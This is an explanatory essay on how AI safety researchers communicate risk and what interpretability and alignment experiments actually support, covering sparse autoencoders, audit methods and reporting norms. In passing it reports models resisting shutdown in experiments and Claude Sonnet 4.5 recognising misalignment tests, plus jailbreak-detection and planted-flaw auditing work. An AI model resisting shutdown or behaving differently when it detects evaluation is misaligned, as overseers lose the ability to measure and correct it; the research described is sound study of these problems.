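The 5% and 95% thresholds in *Reflections* don't work as a rule for deciding when to act. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 99% if nobody acts and 96% if people do. Acting removes 3 percentage points of risk, but the problem fails the test because 96% is above the 95% limit. If acting instead lowers the risk from 50% to 49.9%, the problem passes, even though acting removes only a thirtieth as much risk.

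Researchers should care about how much difference their work makes. If success is worth $V$ and their work raises its probability from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the work is worth $(p_1 - p_0)V$. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 6% is therefore worth twice as much as raising it from 90% to 90.5%, even though the first project will probably fail and the second will probably succeed.

The odds can still matter indirectly, because they may affect how much difference a given effort can make. Yudkowsky pictures the chance of survival as an S-shaped curve, on which the same effort multiplies the odds by the same amount wherever it starts. The effort that takes 5% to 6% multiplies the odds by about 1.21. Here is what it would do from other starting points:

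| Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 6% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 54.8% | 4.8 |
| 90% | 91.6% | 1.6 |

On this model, a researcher who believes the chance is 0.1% when it is really 5% will undervalue their work by a factor of almost 50. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to himself, working hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50% and easing off when he came to think it was close to zero. No one has shown that real research follows this curve, and the first few people to try a neglected method might make an unusually large difference even when success is unlikely. But if the curve is roughly right, exaggerated pessimism or optimism can mislead even a perfectly rational researcher.

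People's motivation doesn't follow this arithmetic very closely. A researcher who raises a project's chance of success from 5% to 6% still has a 94% chance of seeing it fail. Everyone, including the people who decide on the researcher's next job or grant, can see that failure but not the extra percentage point. Someone on the 90% project will probably share in a success that would very likely have happened without them.

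*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* says that people who lose motivation when the odds are long can try to change their psychology, talk themselves into more hope, or adopt a different goal. Talking themselves into hope leads to bad predictions and silly decisions. A different goal, such as raising the log odds, distorts their choices less. Daily work can also help. Nanda told Wiblin that short feedback loops motivate him a lot, and Gao recommends interpretability partly because researchers can measure their progress in it. Researchers who see frequent results may not need an optimistic long-term forecast to stay motivated.

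### Discouraging people or redirecting them

Critics of a line of research often want its researchers to move to something better. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argued that interpretability was far from being able to detect deception in a model. It called interpretability research "commendable" but suggested other ways to study the problem, such as attacking models with adversarial inputs or building small models that deceive. When Smith and the rest of Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on ambitious reverse-engineering, they invited other researchers to join their new approach. MIRI announced in 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research.

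Whether such a statement helps depends on what people do after they leave a method. Suppose it persuades 20 researchers to leave, and each would be twice as useful on a better method. If 15 switch and 5 quit the field, the field loses 20 units of work and gains 30. If only 8 switch and 12 quit, it loses 20 and gains 16. In general, if the alternative is $k$ times as useful, the statement helps as long as more than one in $k$ of those who leave switch to it. Counting the people who leave a method is therefore not enough to tell whether criticism of it did harm.

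Critics can also be wrong about the alternative. If it is less useful than the original method, their criticism does harm even if everyone switches to it. *Against Almost Every Theory* says it deliberately overstates its claims so that readers will argue back. The introduction warns readers of this, but people who hear the claims second-hand won't know to discount them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog essay, calls it unfair to say that interpretability has produced no major innovations. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new interpretability method to find one of the best image classifiers of the time. This example counts against dismissing the whole field, but not against the narrower claim about detecting deception.

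A critic who recommends an alternative gives discouraged readers something else to work on. Nanda told Wiblin that newcomers with no strong preference should probably choose a more neglected area than interpretability. He said interpretability attracts too many people compared with other safety research, partly because its puzzles are so appealing and partly because it has better teaching materials. But he thinks people exaggerate how easily researchers can move between areas, and that he would be much less effective in another one. In his essay, Yudkowsky recommended an attitude to people who had lost faith in their plans, but suggested hardly any research for them to do.

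Redirection can also go too far if everybody follows the same verdict. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes researchers as excited after a breakthrough in 2023, "confused and miserable" by 2024–2025, and now getting excited again. If people joined and left the field with each change of mood, most would arrive late. One commenter on Gao's essay was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking different approaches, because researchers learn more that way as long as both companies publish.

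### Whether researchers may shade the message

Shading a message means making it more hopeful or more alarming than one's real view for the effect on listeners. Yudkowsky's main objection to this is that if good people lie, their words stop carrying information. Reassurances can be analysed with the same arithmetic as test results. Suppose listeners think there is a 50% chance that a model is safe. An honest expert calls it safe whenever it is, and mistakenly does so in 10% of the cases where it isn't. Hearing "it's safe" should then raise their probability to 91%. If the expert also wants to keep people hopeful, and so calls it safe in 60% of the unsafe cases, the same words should raise it only to 63%.

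The shading undermines the expert's true reassurances as well as the false ones. If the listeners find out, they will stop relying on an expert who is still often right. It is worse if they don't find out, because they will then put the probability at 91% when they should put it at 63%.

Exaggerated alarm does the same harm. Nanda told Wiblin about experiments in which models had resisted being shut down. A colleague read the models' reasoning and found that they were trying to finish the maths problems they had been given. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the problems, the resistance fell to zero. Nanda wants his team to tell decision-makers when a demonstration isn't scary, so that they will believe the team when one is.

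The best reply is that honest words can leave people with false beliefs. An official who hears that no method is highly reliable may conclude that none is worth funding, which Nanda doesn't believe. Tone can mislead too. One person who replied to Yudkowsky's essay had a brother who ignored AI risk because Yudkowsky struck him as an alarmist. (Another replied that without Yudkowsky, far fewer people would have taken the problem seriously.) So researchers have good reason to consider how an audience will hear them, and to add that an unreliable method can still be useful.

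But this justifies only changes that bring the listener's belief closer to the speaker's. For example, *Reflections* advises against inflating one's pessimism. A researcher who believes the chance of catastrophe is between 80% and 97% could follow that advice by giving the whole range. Giving only the lower figure in order to recruit more people would be shading. One commenter on *Reflections* warned that even talking less about a subject for the sake of publicity is likely to distort how people think about it, including those who keep quiet.

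A reply that is harder to answer is that humanity's survival could seem to justify a little false hope, if it might keep the person who eventually solves alignment in the field. Yudkowsky responds that schemes like this look good only to people who count the immediate benefit and forget how everyone else will react. He offers no data for this prediction. But the false hope would also reach the official deciding whether a company may release a model.

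Researchers who slant their message to keep people in the field also can't know in advance which listeners need more hope and which need more worry. Garriga-Alonso quit because he was optimistic, so a more hopeful message would have given him another reason to leave.

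## What experiments on models allow researchers to claim

When an experiment and its announcement are both public, anyone can check whether the wording matches the evidence. There were several such cases in interpretability research in 2025 and 2026, and at least one in alignment research. In most of them the detailed write-up was fairly careful, and the exaggeration usually appeared in a title, a talk, or a post by somebody who hadn't worked on the experiment.

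### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because most neurons in a language model seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts, when they had hoped each neuron would stand for one. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network fits in more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". The number of possible pairs grows from three with three neurons to almost 500,000 with 1,000 neurons.

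An SAE tries to undo this mixing. It takes the model's internal state at one word, $x$, and approximates it by adding up a few directions from a very long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of component $i$, $f_i$ is how active that component is, and $b$ is a constant. Researchers train the SAE to make the two sides match as closely as possible while keeping nearly every $f_i$ at zero. One common design keeps only the 32 most active components at each word. If the internal state contains 4,096 numbers, those 32 might come from a total of 262,144 components.

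To label a component, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common. They can also turn a component up to see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic did this with a component for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations, so the component affected what the model wrote as well as activating on the topic. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic had found over 30 million components in one medium-sized commercial model, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

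SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction from few components. It doesn't check that these components are the concepts the model uses, though researchers hope they are. Reasons to doubt this soon emerged. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same model got different maps, and a component labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God. An obvious way to settle the question was to use SAEs for a task and compare them with a simpler method.

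### Google DeepMind's negative result

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published such a comparison in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's safeguards). They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on new ones.

The researchers had good reason to expect SAE-based detectors to outperform ordinary probes. An ordinary probe uses every number in the model's internal state, so it can learn to rely on accidents in its training examples, such as a phrase that one jailbreak happens to contain. A detector that can use only a few SAE components, each standing for a real concept, should rely on fewer such accidents and so work better on jailbreaks it has never seen.

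The ordinary probes did better and were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single SAE component couldn't fit even its training examples. One that used about 20 components fitted them and handled similar prompts well, but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap. Ordinary probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the internal state did worse than probes trained on the original, which suggests that the SAE had lost information the task required.

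The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", citing parallel work as well as its own. That decision is about as much as the experiment could support. It covered only one task, and a simple method was already nearly perfect on it, so an SAE had almost no room to do better. The result doesn't rule out that SAEs would help on a task where simple probes perform poorly.

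Some of the parallel work looked for such tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs at first looked promising for jobs such as spotting poor-quality datasets, but that simpler methods could match them. The researchers had wanted SAEs to do better, and they were unusually frank in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They wrote that they had repeatedly been "initially tricked by promising results", and that the improvements disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong competing method. They had published a more favourable account earlier, and told readers that their results were now "substantially more negative".

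Whether a positive result is evidence for an interpretability method depends on how hard the researchers looked for an easier way to get it, which a table of results rarely shows. For example, a paper may correctly report that an SAE found the mislabelled examples in a dataset, but a simpler method might have found them too. Kantamneni and colleagues also kept their own conclusion narrow, writing that they couldn't rule out uses for SAEs on other tasks.

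### Why the team changed direction

The Google DeepMind team announced its turn to practical goals in December 2025, and its leader, Nanda, explained the reasons the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He said the team had spent the first half of 2024 improving how well SAEs could reconstruct a model's internal state, and that he hadn't learned much from it. The work became more productive when the team asked what it could do with the technique. It now chooses proxy tasks, which researchers can check today and which stand in for goals they can't test yet. Smith and the rest of the team recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought, and designing something new only if those fail.

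Nanda's other example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had scored 0% on tests for misalignment, but it was very good at recognising the tests, so reporting the score alone would have been accurate but would have misled readers. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's internal activity on prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and took the difference. Subtracting that difference while the model ran seemed to stop it from recognising that it was in a test, so the researchers could try again to measure its alignment.

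In the talk, Nanda used an expletive to dismiss the history of ambitious reverse-engineering as basically "useless" for this purpose, which was much blunter than anything in the team's March results. His summary of what the team had learned about SAEs was more informative. He said SAEs are "actually pretty great" when researchers don't know what is going on inside a model and need ideas. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, he said, SAEs work less well than simple probes and adding or subtracting a direction. The first point fits AuditBench, where an SAE gave the investigator the idea of asking about AI policy.

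Saying "SAEs failed" is therefore underclaiming, and Anthropic has continued to use them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called SAEs a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour but described two drawbacks. A short conversation can activate thousands or even millions of components, and many of these track uninteresting properties such as syntax. The researchers tried a variant that averages the model's internal state over a whole turn of the conversation before splitting it into components. In one example, a model had claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9 (it is 88). The usual SAE mostly showed components for digits and arithmetic, while the variant's most active component was for wrong answers in number puzzles.

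An AI judge preferred the variant's components to the usual SAE's 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. But when the judge had to use the components to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the variant and 95% with the usual SAE. Anthropic's researchers reported both comparisons and asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. This is a good way to publish an early result, because anyone who quotes the 77% can also see that the variant did worse on the other test.

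The disappointment over SAEs may also have more to do with the habits of interpretability researchers than with their results. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page annotating rap verses about the field, compares them with researchers who work on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Post-training also had supposed breakthroughs that turned out to result from contaminated data, but nobody declared a crisis, and the researchers "simply carried on with their work and made progress". The comparison is a little generous, since post-training researchers can see whether the product improves. But it suggests that outsiders shouldn't compare how badly two fields are doing by how much their members complain.

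### Good scores from random networks

SAEs have far too many components for people to check by hand, so researchers grade the components' labels automatically. In one method, called fuzzing, a language model is given a component's label and some passages in which certain words are marked. The marked words activated the component in only some of the passages. The more accurately the model identifies those passages, the higher the label's score.

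Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked what a high automated interpretability score proves. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. Such a copy has learned nothing and can't produce a sensible sentence. For another comparison, they fed the trained models random noise in place of words, with new noise each time a word appeared.

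In the largest model, the labels scored about as well on the random networks as on the trained one. Only the version that received noise scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the internal states of trained and random networks about equally well.

A random network passes along information about which word it has just read. An SAE can turn that into a component that responds to a single word, which is very easy to label and grade. Heap and colleagues looked for this by measuring how widely each component's activity spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers handle more abstract concepts. In the random ones, it did not grow and was generally lower, a difference that the usual scores did not reflect.

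Researchers who report a label score should therefore report the random network's score next to it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that labels from a trained model score .80, and the same procedure gets .78 from a random network. The .80 is then weak evidence of learned concepts. Researchers can run this check on any open model, and Heap and colleagues recommend doing so routinely.

Their title is stronger than their results. In the text they write that the scores are similar "in many settings", and they call the common metrics useful but insufficient. The scores of trained and random networks differed more for the smaller models, and an earlier study of very small models had found that the scores distinguished the two well. One standard measure compares how well a model predicts text before and after the SAE's reconstruction replaces its internal state. This measure is uninformative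 for a random network, which predicts terribly either way. The experiment also doesn't undermine the Golden Gate demonstration, which rested on a change in the model's behavior. A reader who remembers only the title might wrongly conclude that the experiment showed SAE components to be meaningless.

### The claim that neurons are already readable

In an October 2026 essay for Goodfire, Nick Cammarata suggested that researchers might not have needed SAEs, because most neurons make sense by themselves. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counted each side, or pole, separately. In Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. He didn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

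To reach a figure like 90%, somebody has to look at what activates a pole and judge whether one description covers it. Cammarata did this with the help of modern AI tools. IBTimes UK reported that a technical companion paper to this preliminary audit was still to come, so at first other researchers had his examples but not his full method.

Some of the examples are persuasive. One neuron in a leading language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and both contained "pr" words. If the mixture had been arbitrary, this check would have shown it.

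Other parts of the argument are harder to test. Cammarata wrote that a neuron with two or three meanings should count as one neuron "with a few grouped meanings", because the network treats those meanings as similar. He also wrote that a neuron often appears to have several meanings because the observer hasn't found a good explanation yet. This may be right, but it makes it hard to use any neuron as evidence against the theory, because a clever enough person or language model can find something in common between almost any two things.

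A control like the one for SAEs would measure the method's false alarm rate. Researchers could mix the examples that activate two unrelated poles, present them as if they came from one pole, and use the same tools to look for its main job. The 90% would be impressive if the tools hardly ever found one, but it would mean much less if they found one for half of the mixtures.

According to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), Cammarata separated what he had seen from what he hoped. He argued that networks organise their neurons by grouping related things, that modern tools make this much easier to see than people expect, and that each neuron someone understands makes the next one easier. He labelled "highly speculative" his further suggestion that this might be most of what interpretability needs, possibly in the near term. According to Head Topics' *New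 AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he also revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that his famous neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share.

His admirers mostly ignored the labels. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that it might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history", and another OpenAI employee hoped alignment could now start to become a normal science. Zvi, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quoted an observer who was puzzled by the split in the posts they saw. Half came from OpenAI people outside interpretability, who hailed the essay like the second coming of Christ, and half came from interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, who thought it was fine.

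Nanda was one of the less enthusiastic specialists. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several neurons that were supposed to have a single meaning still seemed to him to have more than one. He also objected that knowing what each neuron does isn't enough to know what the neurons do together. Hindustan Times reported his example that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with one for socks.

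This objection would stand even if the 90% were exactly right. Suppose an explanation of some behaviour involves ten poles, each with an independent 90% chance of having one main job. The chance that all ten do is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and most behaviours probably involve more than ten. The 2–4% that Cammarata doesn't understand could also matter a lot, since even 2% of a million neurons would be 20,000.

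Readers can also easily draw too much from *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. The essay says researchers and grantmakers often treat "neurons have several meanings" and "the network stores more concepts than it has neurons" as the same claim, which has led to confused research proposals. The second claim implies the first, but not vice versa. So if every neuron strictly had one meaning, superposition would be false. But if a test counts a neuron with three grouped meanings as having one job, superposition could still be true in a network where 100% of neurons pass.

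The comparisons with older figures did the most to make the result look like a sudden leap. Here are four attempts to count readable neurons:

| Model | What counted as readable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 2023 project | A machine-written explanation predicts the neuron's activity well | 1.7% |
| An older Anthropic experiment | A person can quickly find a clear hypothesis | 35%, or 60% after a change of design |
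| GPT-2 XL, Cammarata's 2026 sample | The neuron has one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's 2026 audit | The pole has one main job | about 90% |

The model, the tools, the unit of counting and the definition of success all changed between the 1.7% and the 90%. The two rows for GPT-2 XL are the fairest comparison because the model stayed the same, but the rise from 1.7% to 70% still reflects both better tools and an easier test. In the harder 2023 test, a language model had to use the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each word. Cammarata could separate the two effects by putting his new explanations through the 2023 test.

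*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an experiment in which researchers changed the function that neurons compute, and the share of neurons that people could quickly interpret rose from 35% to 60%. The 35% starting point is a useful check on the 1.7%, which alone could suggest that almost all neurons were unreadable until October 2026. The researchers also warned that their change might have hidden some concepts and made them harder to find. Their percentage couldn't measure this effect, and the 90% could likewise miss hidden concepts.

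### A goal for 2027

Amodei published his essay on interpretability in April 2025, one month after Google DeepMind's negative results. He wrote that recent progress had made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He said he would bet strongly that, on its current trajectory, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. This prediction is easy to confuse with Anthropic's goal, which he also gave in the essay, of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

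It would be unfair to call the essay wrong if Anthropic misses this goal, because a goal isn't a forecast. But the chief executive of a leading AI company set it in an essay that encouraged scientists to join the field and governments to adopt export controls, partly to give interpretability time to mature. Many readers would have inferred that success by 2027 was at least fairly likely. He could have prevented this by stating how likely he thought it was.

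The goal is also hard to check because "reliably" and "most" are not quantified and the essay does not list the model problems. In AuditBench, the investigator did far better on some groups of models than on others, so Anthropic could declare success based on the easiest group while its critics declared failure based on the hardest. The goal would be easier to check if it named the kinds of planted problem, the ways of planting them, and the detection and false alarm rates.

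Amodei's evidence was promising but much narrower than the goal. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help people who know there is a flaw to find. It provides little evidence of how often they would catch a problem that arose naturally in a model everyone assumed was fine. Amodei also wrote that the methods still had to scale.

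On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team reported in Lindsey's "Interpretability team priorities update" that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. The team said it would concentrate on translation. Anthropic's research page describes the same change, from mapping internal mechanisms to techniques that let people understand a model's inner workings in plain language. In one project, the researchers trained Claude to turn its own internal activity into readable text.

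Lindsey's update is compatible with the 2027 goal, because Amodei wanted to detect most problems, and a company might do that without explaining everything. Anthropic already runs monitors based on the translation tools in production. But the team wrote that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. With 2027 a few weeks away, that makes it unlikely that the goal has been met early.

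It is easy to mistake "tractable" for "accurate". "The model suspects that this is a test" is much more convincing than "component 81,204 is active", even if both are wrong. In experiments by Szablewski and colleagues, the success of a method that describes internal activity in words depended heavily on how they had planted the quirk. When researchers tell officials that they can now read a model's internal activity as text, they should also say how often the text misses what they planted.

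The update is a good example of how to state limits. It describes what proved difficult and what is working, reports a real use, and says how far people should rely on it. It calls full explanations difficult without claiming that Gao and others who still want them will never get them.

### Which alignment training carried over

Alignment researchers can nearly always train a model to do better on a particular test, but they want it to behave well in situations that nobody thought to test. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published "Teaching Claude Why", a set of experiments on older Claude models that compared several kinds of training by how far the improvement generalized.

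The most direct approach was to train a model on cases like those in the test. This raised its test score but didn't improve its results in separate audits of its behaviour. The model had apparently learned how to handle that type of case and little else.

A less direct approach worked much better. The researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested whether it misbehaved when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though the training examples looked quite different from the test cases. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

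Researchers can fairly say that some alignment training carries over to very different situations, and that the kind of training matters a great deal. The near-zero figure needs more care because it comes from one test, with fictional dilemmas, on models that Anthropic has since replaced. A model might also recognise such dilemmas as a test, which would make its good behaviour there weaker evidence about real use. The measurements also don't fully support the title, because a model that has learned to act like the sensible adviser in its training examples might produce the same results as one that has learned *why* it should behave well.

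Seven months later, Lindsey's update stated that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Anthropic's earlier result, though a journalist could easily present it as a retraction. Kutasov and colleagues had also found a kind of training that didn't generalise. Their successes refute the claim that alignment training *never* generalises, but it could still *often* generalise poorly if most attempts fail and a few well-chosen ones succeed.

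Both could also be true if training that works on one distant test fails on the next. Researchers can find out by testing each kind of training in many situations that don't resemble its examples, and by publishing the failures along with the successes. This is unattractive to a developer who wants a good score to announce. Training directly on cases like the test is a simple way to raise a score, and the separate audits revealed how little the model had gained from it.

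## What published papers report, and the norms proposed for them

The word "underclaiming" comes from Samuel Bowman's *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), a paper on natural language processing. Bowman thought that researchers tired of hype had overcorrected.

### Old failures and rigged tests

One of Bowman's examples is a sound 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. People could still answer the questions, but the score of the best model in the study fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, which halved the shortfall. Researchers kept citing the 2017 result, often without mentioning which models had failed. An award-winning paper from 2020 used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

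Long delays between a model's release and published analyses of it were common. Bowman randomly sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, which came out in 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model, DeBERTa, got 96%. Researchers could have run most of their BERT analyses on DeBERTa with no changes.

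Another example involves tests whose writers try out questions on a model and keep the ones it gets wrong. That model scores 0% by construction, and similar models will also do badly. Bowman points out that somebody could build such a test against a careful human, because people disagree about many of the "right" answers. Yet one paper cited low scores on a test of this kind as evidence that language models ignore negation. Similarly, a safety researcher who collects only the jailbreaks that worked can't use them to estimate how often jailbreaks work.

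Bowman gives two main reasons why this does harm. Suppose a company screens job applicants with a language model and can see that the model is useful. If researchers say that the model doesn't understand language, the company will probably stop listening to them and may ignore their accurate warning that the model is biased. The second reason is that people who underestimate today's systems will prepare too late for stronger ones. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper has no data on how companies or governments react.

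Bowman advises researchers who describe a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the testers set out to trick it or a model like it. He proposed no matching rule for successes because developers try to reproduce successes in the next generation of models and avoid repeating failures. That reasoning is weaker for alignment, because a training method that worked on an old model may fail on one that recognises tests. Safety researchers should therefore give the same details when they report a success.

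One early reader agreed that the papers contained mistakes but doubted that they were meant to counter hype, because academics also underclaim in fields that have none. They want older methods to look bad next to their own or their problem to look unsolved, or they copy a citation without checking it. Some of the papers Bowman criticised cited the SQuAD failures and then presented a new method that was supposed to fix them, which suggests that the aim was not to lower expectations. Another reader described a paper that highlighted a score of 91% on an ethics test where GPT-3 had scored 52%, about the same as guessing. With better instructions and a few examples, GPT-3 scored 84%.

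Bowman largely accepted this and conceded that the kinder explanation, offered partly to avoid losing the readers whose work the paper criticised, was a little too charitable. Researchers' motives for underclaiming affect the remedy. A warning about its dangers might persuade those who are trying to correct hype, but if they are trying to promote a new method, reviewers will have to check how hard they tried to get a good score out of the old one. In the ethics paper, the same comparison made GPT-3 look too weak and the new model's lead look too large.

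### Counting overclaims in interpretability papers

Bowman chose examples of underclaiming and didn't estimate how common it is. Researchers have tried to count overclaims in interpretability. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence into three levels, from lowest to highest: correlations, the effects of changing something inside the model, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. A probe supplies only correlational evidence, so it can support "this layer contains information that predicts refusal", but not "this layer computes refusal".

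One study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, and judged 53.5% of the claims too strong (95% interval 44–63%). Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't seem to be the cause.

The exact percentage could easily have been different. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the judgements with some human oversight, and when the same model repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the share fell to 41.9%. The count also depends on how strong a claim "encodes" is taken to make. The instructions for the AI annotators put "the model encodes X" at the highest level, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to researchers puts "X encodes Y" at the lowest. A paper that followed the checklist could therefore have been counted as overclaiming. Joshi and colleagues ask people not to cite the figure as evidence that the findings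 are unreliable, since it measures only how readers might misunderstand the wording.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to list the assumptions behind their causal claims, test at least one, and explain what would change if it were false. Researchers often change one direction in a model's internal activity, see the behaviour change, and conclude that they have found the cause. But in one case, changing a different direction at right angles to the first had the same effect, so that conclusion rests on assumptions. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. They also report finding no such section in a larger set of 30 papers, but the people who coded those 30 read only abstracts and basic details such as titles, so they could hardly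 have found a section in the main text.

### Navaie's two audits

In July 2026 Navaie reported a pilot audit of ten alignment papers, which looked for five practices:

| Practice | Papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Meets the marker for transparency | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
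| Meets the marker for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |

The intervals are wide because the sample has only ten papers. They also don't account for coding errors, which nobody can estimate because Navaie coded every paper alone. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way. All four papers that reported worst-case results were about attacking or defending models, so worst-case testing may be rare in the rest of the field.

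Navaie argues that even the upper limit of 28% shows independent verification can't be common. This is fair for verification before publication, but a paper can hardly cite a replication of itself on the day it appears, because other teams need to read it before repeating the work. To find out how often anybody checks alignment results, researchers would have to follow the papers for a few years after publication.

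In a separate exercise, Navaie scored eight influential papers on eight principles, with 0 for absent, 1 for partial and 2 for fully met. All eight papers scored 0 for a structured account of uncertainty. A second person scored three of the papers, and agreement between the two scorers was 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is encouraging, but it covers only 24 of the 64 scores. The write-up also mistakenly describes independent verification as near zero in every group of papers, although three of the four groups averaged between 0.75 and 1. On this principle, a score of 1 means that a team checked its own work thoroughly but documented no outside check.

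Nine of ten papers in the first audit discussed uncertainty, while all eight in the second scored 0 for it, mainly because the two audits set different standards. A paper passes the first if its limitations section goes beyond boilerplate. For full marks in the second, its authors must list their assumptions, the known unknowns and the ways the method could fail, and say what evidence would prove them wrong. A team that writes "our results may not hold for larger models" could pass the first audit without saying how likely this is or how anyone would find out.

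This explains why no paper scored 2, but not why every paper scored 0, since the rules give 1 for discussing uncertainty in an unstructured way. The two audits used different samples, which might account for some of the difference. Coders also had to choose the lower score when in doubt.

### A code for safety research

The eight principles come from a code that Navaie proposes for alignment research. Here is roughly what a paper needs for a score of 2 on each:

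| Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Release enough code, data and test details for others to examine the work, or document what is missing and why |
| Full reporting | Report failures, funding, conflicts of interest and any special access, and give readers a way to get errors corrected |
| Claims in proportion to evidence | Use clear measures and comparisons, with at least one check of robustness |
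| Independent verification | Have outsiders repeat or attack the central result, or publish a package and protocol for doing so |
| Care of research materials | Keep numbered versions at a permanent address, with a named maintainer |
| Red-teaming | Attack the method systematically, and report which attacks worked |
| Uncertainty | List assumptions, unknowns and possible failures, and say what would refute the claim |
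| Use in decisions | State what the result does and does not imply, and when people should stop relying on it |

The requirements grow with the stakes. Researchers who are exploring an idea only have to label their guesses, keep a short list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Those who claim a method reduces the risk of catastrophe need an outside check and a red-team report. Anyone who uses a result to justify releasing a model has to follow all eight principles.

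Researchers sometimes shouldn't publish everything. For example, a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. Navaie gives them four options: release everything, remove the dangerous details, share the material only with vetted outsiders, or announce it now and release it later. A committee of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer independent of the study and an outside expert makes the decision. Its members write down who could misuse the material, how much harm is plausible, whether redaction or limited access would be enough, which option they chose and when they will reconsider. They sign a public record of the decision. If somebody challenges the decision, a second committee with at least half new members reviews it.

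This procedure works better for jailbreaks than for trade secrets. Navaie intends the four options to also cover commercial confidentiality, but the committee's questions are about misuse. A company that withholds an embarrassing test result to protect its sales couldn't sensibly answer them. Navaie's comparison with the drug industry suggests a better rule. Drug companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial plans and data on side effects, so an AI company could keep its training methods secret and publish its safety results.

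### What it would cost, and who would enforce it

Navaie lists the work involved, mainly documentation, packaging, outside verification and coordination, but doesn't estimate how much there would be. A large company could handle it more easily than a university group with two students. Navaie therefore wants funders to pay for replications and computing time, and concedes that strict rules might slow exploratory research.

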